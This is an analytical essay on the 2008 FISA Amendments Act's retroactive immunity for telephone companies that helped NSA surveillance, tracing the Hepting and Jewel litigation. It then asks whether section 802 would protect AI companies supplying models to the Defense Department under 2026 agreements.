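# The 2008 telecom immunity law as a precedent for shielding AI companies from liability

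## The surveillance programme, the lawsuits and the decision to grant immunity

The FISA Amendments Act of 2008 is a United States law that mostly governs how the government may collect the communications of people abroad for foreign intelligence. Section 802 of the Act also ended dozens of lawsuits against AT&T and other telephone companies. Customers had accused the companies of helping the National Security Agency (NSA) intercept communications without court orders. Section 802 allowed the Attorney General to certify to the court that a company met one of the statute's grounds for immunity. If substantial evidence supported the certification, the judge had to dismiss the case.

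This protection is called retroactive immunity because it covers acts committed before the law existed, while prospective immunity covers later acts. Both are liability shields, a broader term for any rule that bars, limits or shifts what a company may owe. The 2008 law is relevant to artificial intelligence because AI companies (here, developers of advanced models such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) have since taken on national-security work. Anyone who wants Congress to shield them can point to 2008, when it shielded another industry after a long public argument.

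### What the NSA did

Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) in response to companies secretly helping the NSA. From 1945 to 1975, in an operation called Shamrock, RCA Global and ITT World Communications gave the agency and its predecessors copies of millions of international telegrams. At the peak, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 a month. Senator Dianne Feinstein recounted this history in the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2007* (2008). She said the companies' own lawyers had warned against taking part, but the companies went ahead on condition that the Attorney General, and later the President, personally assured them of protection from lawsuits.

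FISA replaced such assurances with rules. The government generally needed an order from a special court to wiretap inside the United States for foreign intelligence. A company had immunity if it helped under a court order, or if it had a written statement from the Attorney General that the law required no warrant, that the government had met all statutory requirements, and that it needed the specific assistance.

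Shortly after 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to work outside these rules. By the administration's account, the agency intercepted international calls and e-mails when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an affiliated group. Intelligence officials made that judgement without court review. FISA allowed some surveillance of Americans' communications without a warrant, but only for 72 hours in an emergency or 15 days after a declaration of war. The NSA's warrantless programme ran for more than five years.

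The public learned of the surveillance programme on 16 December 2005, when James Risen and Eric Lichtblau reported in the *New York Times* that the NSA had monitored hundreds, perhaps thousands, of people in the United States. Bush confirmed the core of the story. His lawyers argued that the Constitution gave him the power to eavesdrop on an enemy in wartime, and that Congress had endorsed the use of that power when it authorised military force in September 2001. On 17 January 2007 the Attorney General announced that the surveillance would continue under orders of the FISA court, and that date became the cut-off in the immunity proposals.

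Bush confirmed only part of what he had authorised. In a July 2007 letter, the Director of National Intelligence, Mike McConnell, wrote that the President had approved "various intelligence activities" and that the government had officially acknowledged just one of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2008) quotes the letter. The lawsuits were largely about the activities the government had not acknowledged. Customers alleged that the companies had given the NSA calling records and access to their networks, and that the NSA had searched millions of communications for patterns.

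### Hepting v. AT&T

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, filed the leading case, *Hepting v. AT&T*, in federal court in San Francisco in January 2006. Its best evidence came from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. Klein swore in a declaration that in 2003 the company had built a locked room at its Folsom Street building in the city, and that only technicians cleared by the NSA could enter. Optical splitters on the fibre cables sent a copy of the internet traffic passing through the building into that room. Colleagues had told him of similar installations in other West Coast cities. Klein did not know what happened to the data inside the room, so his account showed how AT&T could have supplied the traffic but not what the NSA did with it.

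The government, which was not a party, stepped in that May and asked the judge, Vaughn Walker, to dismiss the case. It relied on the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. Only the government can invoke the privilege, which can do anything from excluding a single document to ending the whole case. AT&T filed its own motion to dismiss, claiming immunity. Walker denied both motions on 20 July 2006 and allowed an immediate appeal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hepting v. AT&T*.

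*Court Denies State Secrets Claim in Wiretapping Case* (Aftergood, 2006) calls the ruling a rare judicial denial of a state secrets claim. Walker had first asked whether the alleged secret was still secret. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008), written by an attorney at Congress's research service, explains that the government and AT&T had both said so much in public that the existence of a programme was no longer a secret. This distinguished the case from the old precedent of a spy suing over a secret contract. Walker wrote that dismissing the case at the outset would "sacrifice liberty for no apparent enhancement of security", a line quoted the same day in the blog post *Court rejects government's "state secrets" argument in AT&T case* (2006). He left open whether the privilege might end the case later, once the two sides needed particular evidence.

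Other suits followed quickly, and a federal judicial panel sent them to Walker for joint handling. By October 2007 he had more than forty. Regulators in several states had also opened investigations, which Walker declined to block. The plaintiffs were still far from winning. In a separate case against the NSA, a federal appeals court in Ohio held in 2007 that people who could not prove the agency had listened to them had no standing to sue, and the proof they needed was secret. The appeal in *Hepting* was still undecided in the summer of 2008. On 2 July, in a related case, Walker ruled that FISA's procedure for judges to examine secret evidence in private overrides the state secrets privilege, but that plaintiffs first had to show by other evidence that they had been targets. The immunity law took effect eight days later.

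### What the companies stood to lose

The suits together sought "hundreds of billions of dollars", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 Amendments Act of 2007* (2007). A sum that large is plausible because the statutes set damages per person. FISA entitles a person unlawfully spied on to at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages. (Sebok (2008), a contemporary critic of the immunity bill, gives the figure as "up to" $1,000 in *Is It Constitutional for the Senate to Retroactively Immunize From Civil Liability*, but the statute makes it a minimum.) The Wiretap Act, the general federal law against interception, provides $10,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. The figures below apply those amounts to an assumed class of one million customers, as an illustration and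 not an estimate of what any court would have awarded.

| Basis | Per person | One million customers |
|---|---|---|
| FISA, flat amount | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Wiretap Act, flat amount | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Either law, $100 a day for 1,000 days | $100,000 | $100 billion |

AT&T's net profit for 2007 was about $12 billion, and it had well over a million customers. But each damages figure assumes that the plaintiffs could prove an interception for every member of the class, which the secrecy of the programme made very hard. Several appeals courts also read the Wiretap Act as allowing a judge to award nothing. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee and opposed immunity, pointed out that the companies were in good financial health despite the litigation, and that any enforceable judgment would take years and probably two trips to the Supreme Court. The potential damages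 were enormous, but the companies were unlikely to have to pay them, and each side in Congress tended to mention only one of these facts.

### From the first bill to the June compromise

The administration asked for liability protection in April 2007, as part of a wider request to loosen FISA. In August, Congress passed a temporary measure, the Protect America Act, by 60–28 in the Senate and 227–183 in the House. It gave companies immunity for future help under the new rules but did not affect the pending lawsuits. The Act was due to expire in six months, so Congress had to return to the subject almost at once.

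On 18 October 2007 the Senate Intelligence Committee approved a bill with retroactive immunity, 13–2, after rejecting an amendment by Senator Bill Nelson to remove it, 12–3. Nelson complained that critical documents had reached the committee only 48 hours before the vote. On 15 November the House passed a bill without retroactive immunity, 227–189. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted 12–7 against striking immunity, but then voted 10–9, on party lines, to send forward only the surveillance half of the bill, which did not include immunity. The full Senate set that version aside. On 12 February 2008 it defeated an amendment to remove immunity, 31–67, and passed the Intelligence Committee's approach, 68–29.

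The House let the stopgap lapse four days later. On 14 March it passed, 213–197, a counter-proposal that gave the companies a way to defend themselves but no immunity. The House of Representatives' *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008) would have let any party submit evidence covered by the state secrets privilege, which the judge would examine in private and rule on. The Attorney General would have to give the court any request or directive the government had sent the company between September 2001 and January 2007. A nine-member commission with subpoena power would investigate the whole programme.

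That position held for three months. In June negotiators produced a new bill, H.R. 6304, that restored immunity on the Senate's terms but had judges review the certifications somewhat more closely. The Senate's February text had let a court reject a certification only for abuse of discretion, and had given plaintiffs no stated right to submit anything to the court. The new bill required certifications to be supported by "substantial evidence" and let both sides file documents and arguments. It also ordered inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, to review the programme. The House passed it on 20 June, 293–129, and the Senate on 9 July, 69–28. President Bush signed it the next day.

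Liu describes three Senate amendments that failed. Senator Arlen Specter's would have let a suit continue if the court found the underlying surveillance unconstitutional. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse wanted the Attorney General to certify that the company had held a "good faith and reasonable belief" that it was acting lawfully. Senator Jeff Bingaman's would have paused the suits until 90 days after the inspectors general had reported, so that Congress would know what conduct it was immunizing.

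### The case for immunity, and the answers to it

Supporters of immunity argued first that the companies had acted in good faith. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had read the letters that officials sent to the companies at regular intervals from soon after the attacks. Officials wrote in every letter that the President had authorised the activity, and in all but one that the Attorney General had determined it to be lawful. In the exception, which covered less than sixty days, they relied on the President's counsel instead. That letter almost certainly dates from March 2004, when the leaders of the Justice Department refused to approve a renewal. The committee took no position on whether the programme was legal, but concluded that companies asked for help in those circumstances had acted in good faith. Its chairman, John Rockefeller, wrote that the administration should answer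 for the programme, rather than the companies. Republican senators also cited the common-law principle that a private citizen who helps the police in good faith should not be held liable for doing so.

Leahy replied that Congress had written FISA to replace that principle with clear instructions. A company with a court order or the proper written statement was already immune, and Walker had rejected the common-law defence. Leahy had the stronger legal argument. By the committee's description, the letters gave general assurances that the programme was legal, while the 1978 rules called for a statement that no warrant was required and that every statutory requirement had been met. A telephone company's lawyers could tell the difference. The fairness argument is stronger for the autumn of 2001 than for 2005, when the companies had had four years to ask questions, but the immunity covered the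 whole period. Congress declined to adopt Whitehouse's amendment, which would have required the Attorney General to certify good faith, so under the final law a letter of the right kind was enough.

The second argument concerned future cooperation. Intelligence agencies depend on private networks, and the committee feared that without retroactive immunity companies would hesitate over lawful requests or insist on going to court first. Leahy answered that the bill itself would compel companies to cooperate and that they already had immunity for complying with lawful requests. He thought granting retroactive immunity was the greater danger, and quoted Jim Dempsey of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who had told the committee that a carrier facing an improper request in the next crisis would have to guess whether Congress would later forgive it for complying. *Protect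 America Act of 2007* (2008), an unsigned survey in the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, went further and proposed that the government pay the legal fees of companies that successfully challenge an unlawful order.

On 22 February 2008, with the stopgap law expired, McConnell and the Attorney General told Congress that some companies had held back on new surveillance. Within hours, officials reported that the last of them had agreed to go ahead. The supporters' worry therefore had some basis, but the hesitation was brief and ended more than four months before any company had retroactive immunity.

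The committee recognised the incentive problem. It limited retroactive immunity to a closed period and described it as "a one-time response to an unparalleled national experience". The word "unparalleled" is hard to accept, because companies had already helped the NSA in Operation Shamrock, relying on personal assurances, and FISA was meant to stop them from doing so again. One carrier, Qwest, had refused to join the new programme.

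The supporters' strongest argument was that secrecy kept the companies from defending themselves. The government claimed privilege over whether any particular company had helped, so a company with a valid court order could not produce it, and a company that had done nothing could not prove that. Opponents did not deny that this was unjust, but they answered that judges could review the evidence in private. Leahy noted that Walker was already handling classified material with no reported leaks, and the House bill of March would have written such a procedure into law. The senators who favoured immunity did not trust it. Jon Kyl quoted a committee aide who compared the lawsuits to litigating the legality of Enigma code-breaking during the Second World War. Even if Kyl was right about the risk of leaks, the companies were unable to defend themselves because of a privilege that the government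 controlled. That justified letting a judge see the letters and orders, but it did not by itself justify excusing a company whose papers, once a judge had seen them, fell short of what the statute required.

### What Congress passed over

The most developed alternative was substitution, in which the government replaces the company as defendant, so the case continues but the company does not pay. Congress had done this for makers of the 1976 swine flu vaccine and for contractors in atomic weapons tests. Specter's bill, shaped in part by Whitehouse, would have applied it to companies that had received the written assurances, provided the FISA court found either that the request met the 1978 standard or that the company had reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. The bill would not have covered help that went beyond the written request. The government would have given up its usual immunity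 from suit, and plaintiffs could still have demanded documents from the companies.

Kyl objected that this last feature defeated the purpose, because a company would pay no damages but would still face depositions, and the case would still reveal who had helped. He also thought the FISA court, whose judges mainly issue warrants, was the wrong place to decide such disputes. These objections are fair as points about secrecy but weaker as points about fairness to the companies, since substitution removed the damages entirely. The Senate Judiciary Committee did not approve Specter's bill in December 2007, and the Senate rejected substitution 30–68 in February 2008.

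Indemnification, a government promise to pay any damages awarded against the companies, would have kept them in the case. Senator Christopher Bond and three Republican colleagues opposed it. They argued that a lawsuit hurts a company's reputation and share price even if someone else pays, that taxpayers should not finance suits the senators considered frivolous, and that continued litigation risked more leaks.

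A cap on damages would have dealt most directly with the fear of ruinous liability, but it seems to have received the least attention. The *Protect America Act of 2007* survey lists four options under discussion in Congress (blanket immunity, targeted immunity, substitution and indemnification), and neither that list nor the amendments pending in the Senate just before the February votes included a cap. Such caps were already familiar from laws such as the federal law on debt collectors, which limits a class's statutory damages to the lesser of $500,000 and one per cent of the collector's net worth. A similar limit would have reduced the billions in the table above to a sum any telephone company could pay, while still allowing a court to rule on whether the surveillance was legal. It would not have addressed secrecy, which may be why supporters of immunity did not pursue it.

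The last option was to pay the people whose claims Congress was cancelling. Anthony Sebok, a law professor at Cardozo School of Law, argued in January 2008 that Congress normally did this. When it protected the airlines after 11 September, it set up a fund for the victims' families. Children injured by vaccines got a special court, and the asbestos bills that nearly passed in 2006 would have created a fund as well. Each of these measures, Sebok wrote, took away the right to sue but gave something in return, whereas the telephone companies' customers would get nothing. He thought this might be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in 1882 that a vested right to sue is property, and the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take property without paying for it.

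Sebok overstated the pattern when he wrote that Congress had always attached such a bargain. He himself discusses one exception, a 1947 law that wiped out thousands of wage claims without compensation and survived in court, though he considered that ruling a weak guide to privacy claims. In 2005 Congress also ordered courts to dismiss pending suits against gun makers and created no fund. His examples still show that Congress could have provided compensation, as it often had before. But a surveillance fund would have faced a problem that the 11 September fund did not. The government refused to confirm whose calls the NSA had intercepted and was fighting disclosure, so no customer could have proved a claim. A flat payment to every customer of a participating company would have revealed which companies had taken part.

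## How the immunity worked and how the courts treated it

Immunity under Section 802 takes effect only when the Attorney General acts, so a company cannot claim it on its own, even if it clearly qualifies, and a judge cannot grant it without being asked.

### From lawsuit to dismissal

The process starts with a civil suit against someone for helping an intelligence agency. (If the plaintiff sues in a state court, the case can move to a federal one.) The Attorney General may then certify to the federal judge that at least one of five grounds applies. The text that the House of Representatives passed, and the Senate left unchanged, gives them in this order:

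1. The company helped under an order of the FISA court.
2. It acted on a written certification under one of two older laws. One covers official statements that no warrant is required, and the other covers national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records.
3. It acted on a surveillance directive under FISA's original rule for foreign governments' communications, under the Protect America Act of 2007, or under section 702, the 2008 Act's new system for targeting foreigners abroad.
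4. It helped with an intelligence activity that the President authorised between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007, and that was meant to detect or prevent a terrorist attack on the United States. It also had a written request from the Attorney General, or from the head or deputy head of an intelligence agency, indicating that the President had authorised the activity and that it had been "determined to be lawful".
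5. It did not give the alleged help.

Congress wrote the fourth ground for immunity to cover the warrantless surveillance programme, and it is the only ground that includes dates. It does not specify who had to determine that the activity was lawful, so it covers even the letter that relied on the President's counsel for that determination. The judge checks the letters the company received and does not decide whether the surveillance was legal.

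The other four grounds have no end date, and section 802 applies to suits filed after the Act as well as to those already pending. The first three let the government establish a company's existing immunity without revealing the order behind it. The fifth lets the government clear companies that had not taken part but could not prove it. Because uninvolved companies can also obtain a dismissal, a dismissal does not reveal that a company took part.

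The judge reviews the certification for "substantial evidence". Liu explains that courts use this standard to review federal agencies' findings of fact, and that it resembles the test for upholding a jury's verdict. The judge must dismiss the case if a reasonable person could conclude that the certified facts are true, even if the judge disagrees. The Act provides only that the judge "may" examine the documents the two sides submit, and Liu thought a judge could lawfully dismiss a case after examining the Attorney General's material alone.

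Most of this can happen in secret. If the Attorney General declares that disclosure would harm national security, the judge reads the certification and supporting papers in private, without the plaintiffs. The public order may state only whether the case is dismissed and which legal standards govern, and the judge may not reveal which of the five grounds applied. An order dismissing a suit against a company that copied its customers' e-mail for the NSA would therefore read the same as one dismissing a suit against a company that refused. The Attorney General must report every certification to the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress at least twice a year, but the customers who sued have no right to that information and may never learn why they lost unless the government declassifies the certifications.

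The Attorney General is also free not to certify. Liu pointed out in July 2008 that a certification has to concern a suit already in court. An opponent of the immunity could therefore wait, sue under the next administration and hope that its Attorney General would decline to certify. This made no difference to the suits already pending, because the Bush administration filed its certification before that year's presidential election.

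### State investigations and later surveillance

Like the lawsuits, state investigations could have revealed the companies' role. Section 803 of FISA, which Congress added at the same time, bars states from investigating a communications company's alleged help to an intelligence agency. A state may not require disclosures about that help, penalise the company for it, or sue to enforce a demand for information. The ban is broader than section 802 in one respect, because it applies without any certification and so no judge has to look at what the company did. It also covered pending investigations, including those that Walker had earlier declined to block, and the federal government promptly asked him for judgment against the states.

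For surveillance after 2008, the main protection is a separate release from liability in section 702. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly authorise surveillance of foreigners they reasonably believe are abroad, for up to a year at a time, under procedures that the FISA court reviews. They can direct a communications company to help, and nobody may sue the company for help that complies with the directive. This immunity is prospective and does not depend on a certification, though ground three of section 802 lets the Attorney General use one if the directive has to stay secret.

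### Walker's dismissal

On 21 August 2008 the Ninth Circuit appeals court sent the leading case, *Hepting v. AT&T Corporation* (2008), back to Walker in a two-sentence order. On 19 September the government moved to dismiss all the customers' claims against the companies. Attorney General Michael Mukasey filed a public certification and a classified one. In the public version he confirmed that the government had intercepted terrorist communications but denied that it had run a dragnet of everyone's messages. He certified that the claims fell within "at least one provision" of section 802, which, he added, could mean that a company had given no help at all.

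Judge Walker of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the motion on 3 June 2009. His ruling, *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation* (2009), described section 802 as apparently "sui generis among immunity laws", or in a class of its own. The section gave private parties immunity for past acts that had allegedly violated constitutional rights, and only the executive branch could activate it.

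The plaintiffs argued that the certification was factually wrong because copying as many communications as possible, whoever sent them, could not count as an activity "designed to detect or prevent a terrorist attack". Walker called this a "valiant effort", given that the statute barred them from reading what they were challenging. He wrote that he had examined the Attorney General's submissions, that they met the test, and that the law prohibited him from saying more. The plaintiffs did not appeal that finding, so no higher court reviewed it. The dismissal came five weeks before the inspectors general's report on the programme was due to Congress.

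Walker allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaints because he thought the immunity covered only actions the President had authorised between September 2001 and January 2007. The appeals court later corrected him, saying that only ground four has a time limit. This mattered for four of the complaints, which alleged conduct going back to February 2001. Ground four does not cover conduct that early, so a certification covering it must have rested on another ground, possibly that the companies had not done what the plaintiffs alleged.

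### The constitutional objections

Customers in thirty-three suits appealed, arguing only that section 802 was unconstitutional. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 29 December 2011 in *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, an opinion by Judge Margaret McKeown. She reached the same result as Walker on every constitutional point, though he had found one of them much harder.

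That point was whether section 802 delegated too much power to the Attorney General. Congress cannot hand its lawmaking power to the executive, and when it gives officials discretion it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide them. Section 802 specifies what the Attorney General has to certify but not when he should do it. Walker called this the most serious challenge and ordered extra briefing on it. The government listed other statutes under which an official's certification has legal consequences, but Walker was not satisfied that they were comparable, because section 802 gave the official no instruction. The companies argued that the gap was harmless because Mukasey had certified. Walker answered that an official's zeal in using a statute could not cure a constitutional defect in it.

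Walker still upheld section 802, while calling the question close. He reasoned that the power was narrow and involved no rule-making, that it concerned national security, where Congress may delegate more freely, and that the Senate committee's report made clear that Congress wanted these companies to be immune. McKeown found the question easier. The Supreme Court had struck down only two statutes for delegating too much power, both in 1935, and had accepted standards as loose as the "public interest". She thought section 802's five grounds were specific by comparison. McKeown had the stronger argument on precedent, but Walker had identified a real gap in section 802, which doesn't explain why an Attorney General should protect one qualifying company and not another.

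The plaintiffs also compared section 802 to the line-item veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1998 because it let the President cancel parts of laws that Congress had passed. They argued that the Attorney General's certification cancelled the surveillance laws for chosen defendants. McKeown replied that the laws stayed in force and that the certification only triggered a defence Congress had written. She noted that officials often have such powers. For instance, when the Attorney General certifies that a federal employee was acting within the scope of the job, the government replaces the employee as defendant. That example supports her point about who may trigger a defence, but the plaintiffs in this case had no substitute defendant, because the Senate had rejected substitution for the telephone companies.

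Another objection was that Congress had interfered with the courts by deciding pending cases itself. The Supreme Court held in 1872 that Congress may not dictate how judges weigh evidence. But Congress may change the underlying law, even to end a particular dispute. In 1992 the Court unanimously upheld a logging statute that named the pending lawsuits it was meant to resolve. Walker found section 802 permissible because it created a new immunity and left the judge able to reject a certification. On appeal the plaintiffs called the judge's review of certifications "deferential to the point of meaninglessness". McKeown answered, correctly, that judges routinely review agencies' findings under the same standard. However, a person challenging an agency can normally read the evidence the agency relied on, and these plaintiffs could not.

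The plaintiffs' due process objection centred on this secrecy. They said they had no meaningful notice of the case against them, and that Mukasey, who had publicly supported the immunity, was biased. McKeown held that an Attorney General who certifies facts is not acting as a judge, and that officials may hold views on policy. She reasoned that the plaintiffs had enough notice because they knew the five possible grounds and could argue against each, and they had submitted hundreds of pages of public evidence. Courts had also allowed the government to use secret evidence in designating terrorist organisations, where the stakes for the other side were at least as high. She quoted the Senate committee's view that section 802 expanded judicial review, because the state secrets privilege would probably have prevented any review. The privilege might not have done so, since Walker had refused to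 dismiss *Hepting* on that basis in 2006.

The litigation did not settle Sebok's argument that Congress had to pay for the claims it cancelled. The plaintiffs asked for a fairer procedure, not compensation, and McKeown assumed without deciding that their right to sue was property. But she cited earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that a claim becomes protected property only after a final judgment, so Sebok's argument would probably have failed in that court.

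The plaintiffs then asked the Supreme Court whether Congress could let the Attorney General choose which of two inconsistent legal standards governs a claim, according to SCOTUSblog's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2012). The Obama administration, which had by then taken over the defence of the immunity, argued that it encouraged companies to cooperate against terrorism, as Fox Business' *Supreme Court won't review telecom immunity for surveillance* reported. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) denied the petition on 9 October, with Justice Samuel Alito taking no part. The denial ended the case but set no precedent, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling binds only the federal courts in its region.

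### Suing the government instead: Jewel v. NSA

Both judges relied on the fact that section 802 protects only those who help the government. Customers could still sue the government itself, which McKeown called the primary player in the alleged wiretapping. She accepted that a law closing every court to a plausible constitutional claim would raise a serious question, but wrote that the courts remained open here. She gave the example of *Jewel v. NSA*, which several of the *Hepting* plaintiffs had filed on 18 September 2008, the day before the government moved to dismiss their case against AT&T.

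That was reasonable to say in 2011. On the day it upheld section 802, the Ninth Circuit also reversed a district court's dismissal of *Jewel* for lack of standing, meaning a personal injury that entitles someone to sue. It warned that the plaintiffs might meet "procedural, evidentiary and substantive barriers" later. In 2013, soon after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's surveillance, the district court ruled, as Walker had in 2008, that FISA's procedure for secret evidence overrode the state secrets privilege. In 2017 it ordered the government to hand over the classified material relevant to standing for only the judge to read. The government complied and asserted the state secrets privilege over the material.

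Judge Jeffrey White, who had taken over the case, ruled against the plaintiffs in April 2019. He held that FISA's procedure was available only to people whose communications the government had intercepted, and that the plaintiffs had to prove the interception without the secret evidence. The government's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2022) describes how White treated the public evidence. He found that Klein, the AT&T technician, could "only speculate" about what went on inside the locked room. The plaintiffs also had a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Snowden offered to identify as genuine. White would not rely on it, because the government had not authenticated it and, under the privilege, did not have to say whether it was real. He added that even if the plaintiffs could show standing from public evidence, he would dismiss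 the case, because any proper defence would require state secrets.

By then the government had officially acknowledged that it collected some internet messages from the network's main cables and that it had previously collected records of telephone and internet communications in bulk, in both cases under FISA court orders. It had not acknowledged which companies had helped, so the customers of any one company could not show that their own messages were among those collected.

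The Ninth Circuit rejected the plaintiffs' last appeal in *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2021), an unpublished four-page ruling by a panel that included McKeown. The panel held that the plaintiffs had failed to show that the government had interfered with their communications, even counting the evidence White had excluded, and it did not reach the state secrets question. In early 2022 the Supreme Court held in *FBI v. Fazaga* that FISA's procedure does not displace the state secrets privilege, which removed the legal theory that had allowed *Jewel* to proceed. The Court declined to hear *Jewel* on 13 June 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Jewel v. National Security Agency* (2022). The suit had lasted almost fourteen years without a final ruling on whether the surveillance was legal.

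The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which brought both cases, concluded that the courts had created a "broad national-security exception to the Constitution". That is an advocate's phrase, but *Jewel* was not the only such case to fail. The foundation behind Wikipedia lost on state secrets grounds in its challenge to the NSA, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2023, according to EPIC's *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Case Challenging NSA Surveillance* (2023).

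McKeown was right that section 802 left the courts open to suits against the government, but that did little to help these customers. Section 802 also let a judge read classified papers and use them to dismiss a suit against a company, whereas the customers in *Jewel* could not use the classified papers before the judge to show that they had been spied on.

The customers might have lost against AT&T even if Congress had done nothing. They would have needed to prove the same interceptions, and the government would have claimed the same privilege over the company's role. Section 802 may therefore have taken less from them than its opponents feared in 2008. But it gave the companies a sure and fairly quick way out of the litigation. Walker dismissed the suits less than nine months after Mukasey's certification, while the government spent more than a decade defending *Jewel*.

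## What protects AI companies that work with national-security agencies

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to run their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic, then in a dispute with the department over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, was not among them. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and mentions intelligence, warfighting and administration, but not liability. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use", and asked for their full text. The public therefore cannot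 tell whether the government has promised to pay if someone sues one of the eight companies.

Part of one earlier contract is public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes terms from February and March that allow use for "all lawful purposes" but rule out intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data the government has bought. The department also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The model runs in the cloud behind safety filters that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use it. Warren asked whether the May terms were the same.

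### What a company could be sued for

AT&T's customers sued the company for allegedly giving the NSA the messages it carried for them. An AI company that sells a model to an agency may hand over nothing about its customers. The agency uses the model to sort, translate or summarise data it already has, from its own interception or from a data broker. The people in that data may never have used the company's products.

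The Wiretap Act and FISA both forbid using information from illegal surveillance if the user knows, or has reason to know, where it came from. If an agency unlawfully intercepted Americans' calls and ran a commercial model over the transcripts, plaintiffs suing the AI company would have to show that the company itself, and not only the agency, had used the calls, and that it had reason to know they were illegally intercepted. That would be very hard to show against a manufacturer that delivers a product and has no further part in its use. It would be somewhat easier against a company with OpenAI's arrangement, because OpenAI's filters check how the government uses the model and its staff are on hand. Plaintiffs could cite these safeguards, which OpenAI offers as protection against misuse, as evidence of what the company knew.

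Companies could also face claims unrelated to surveillance. For example, if a model misidentified a target and someone died, relatives could sue for negligence or a defective product. Users could also accuse a company of deceiving them if it had promised that its models would not spy on Americans and the models did. A claim based directly on the Constitution would probably fail, since the Supreme Court refused in 2001 to allow such damages suits against private companies working for the federal government.

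Some of the uses that most worry critics may be legal. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) that the government can buy personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse enough of it could amount to mass surveillance, which no law now prohibits. If he is right, the people affected would have no surveillance claim, and the company would need no liability shield. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is stricter than the law on this point. If the Pentagon violated that restriction, OpenAI could end the contract, but a person the Pentagon had tracked would generally have no right to enforce it.

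AI companies resemble AT&T in one part of their business, because they store their users' conversations. If an agency demands those conversations, much the same laws apply as when it asks a telephone company for its customers' calls or e-mails.

### Whether section 802 covers an AI company

Section 802 protects a "person" who assists "an element of the intelligence community". The U.S. Code's *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government* defines assistance as information, facilities "or another form of assistance", which is broad enough to include access to a model. But the intelligence community includes only parts of the Defense Department, such as the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and not the department as a whole. Section 802 therefore doesn't protect a company whose model helps a combat command plan air strikes. OpenAI excluded the NSA and similar agencies from its contract,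 which also left most of the work under that contract outside section 802.

Under the statute, a "person" can be an electronic communication service provider or someone else, such as a landlord, whom one of the listed orders, certifications or directives may authorise or require to help. The 2008 definition of a provider included telephone companies, e-mail services and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. A public chatbot fits the last category fairly well. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, and exempted only places such as hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants. An AI company that runs its own servers would very likely meet that definition.

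Most of the eight companies would qualify without the 2024 addition. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle sell cloud computing to the public, and SpaceX sells satellite internet access. Reflection is more doubtful because, according to Warren, it had not yet released a model publicly. The definition also covers parents and subsidiaries of the older kinds of provider, but not of the kind added in 2024. If a company qualifies only under the new wording, a separate defence subsidiary could not qualify through its parent.

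A judge might still decide that a company counts as a provider only while it is acting as one. OpenAI would then not be a provider when it supplies a model to a closed military network, even though it also runs a public chatbot. The law's literal text favours the company, because it defines providers by the services they offer and protects "any assistance by that person".

Section 802 protects a company only if the Attorney General certifies that one of five grounds applies. The first three require particular kinds of order, certification or directive, and a contract to supply AI is not one of them. The fourth covers only Bush-era surveillance. The fifth, that the company did not provide the alleged assistance, could help an AI company wrongly accused of running a model for the NSA. Section 802 does not protect a company that did supply the model under an ordinary contract.

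An AI company that hands over its users' conversations under a court order or directive is much better protected, although the future of the directives is uncertain. Section 702, which authorized them, lapsed on 12 June 2026 with the rest of FISA's Title VII, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Section 802 survived because it is in Title VIII. The FISA court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and existing directives stay in force until they expire. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the end date as 17 March 2027.

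The Congressional Research Service notes that the transition rules keep section 702's liability protection for existing directives after the lapse, and that the FISA court can still punish a company for disobeying one. These rules already addressed commentators' worry that companies would refuse to cooperate for fear of being sued, as some had in February 2008. Past help should also remain protected if Congress never revives section 702, because section 802 still lists directives under the Protect America Act, which Congress repealed in 2008. Without a renewal, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target once the current approval expires, and help under those orders would fall under the first ground.

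The administration asked Congress in November to restore section 702. By 18 November Congress had not decided whether to do so through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' communications. At least one bill would also narrow the definition of a provider, which could mean that some AI companies no longer have to help.

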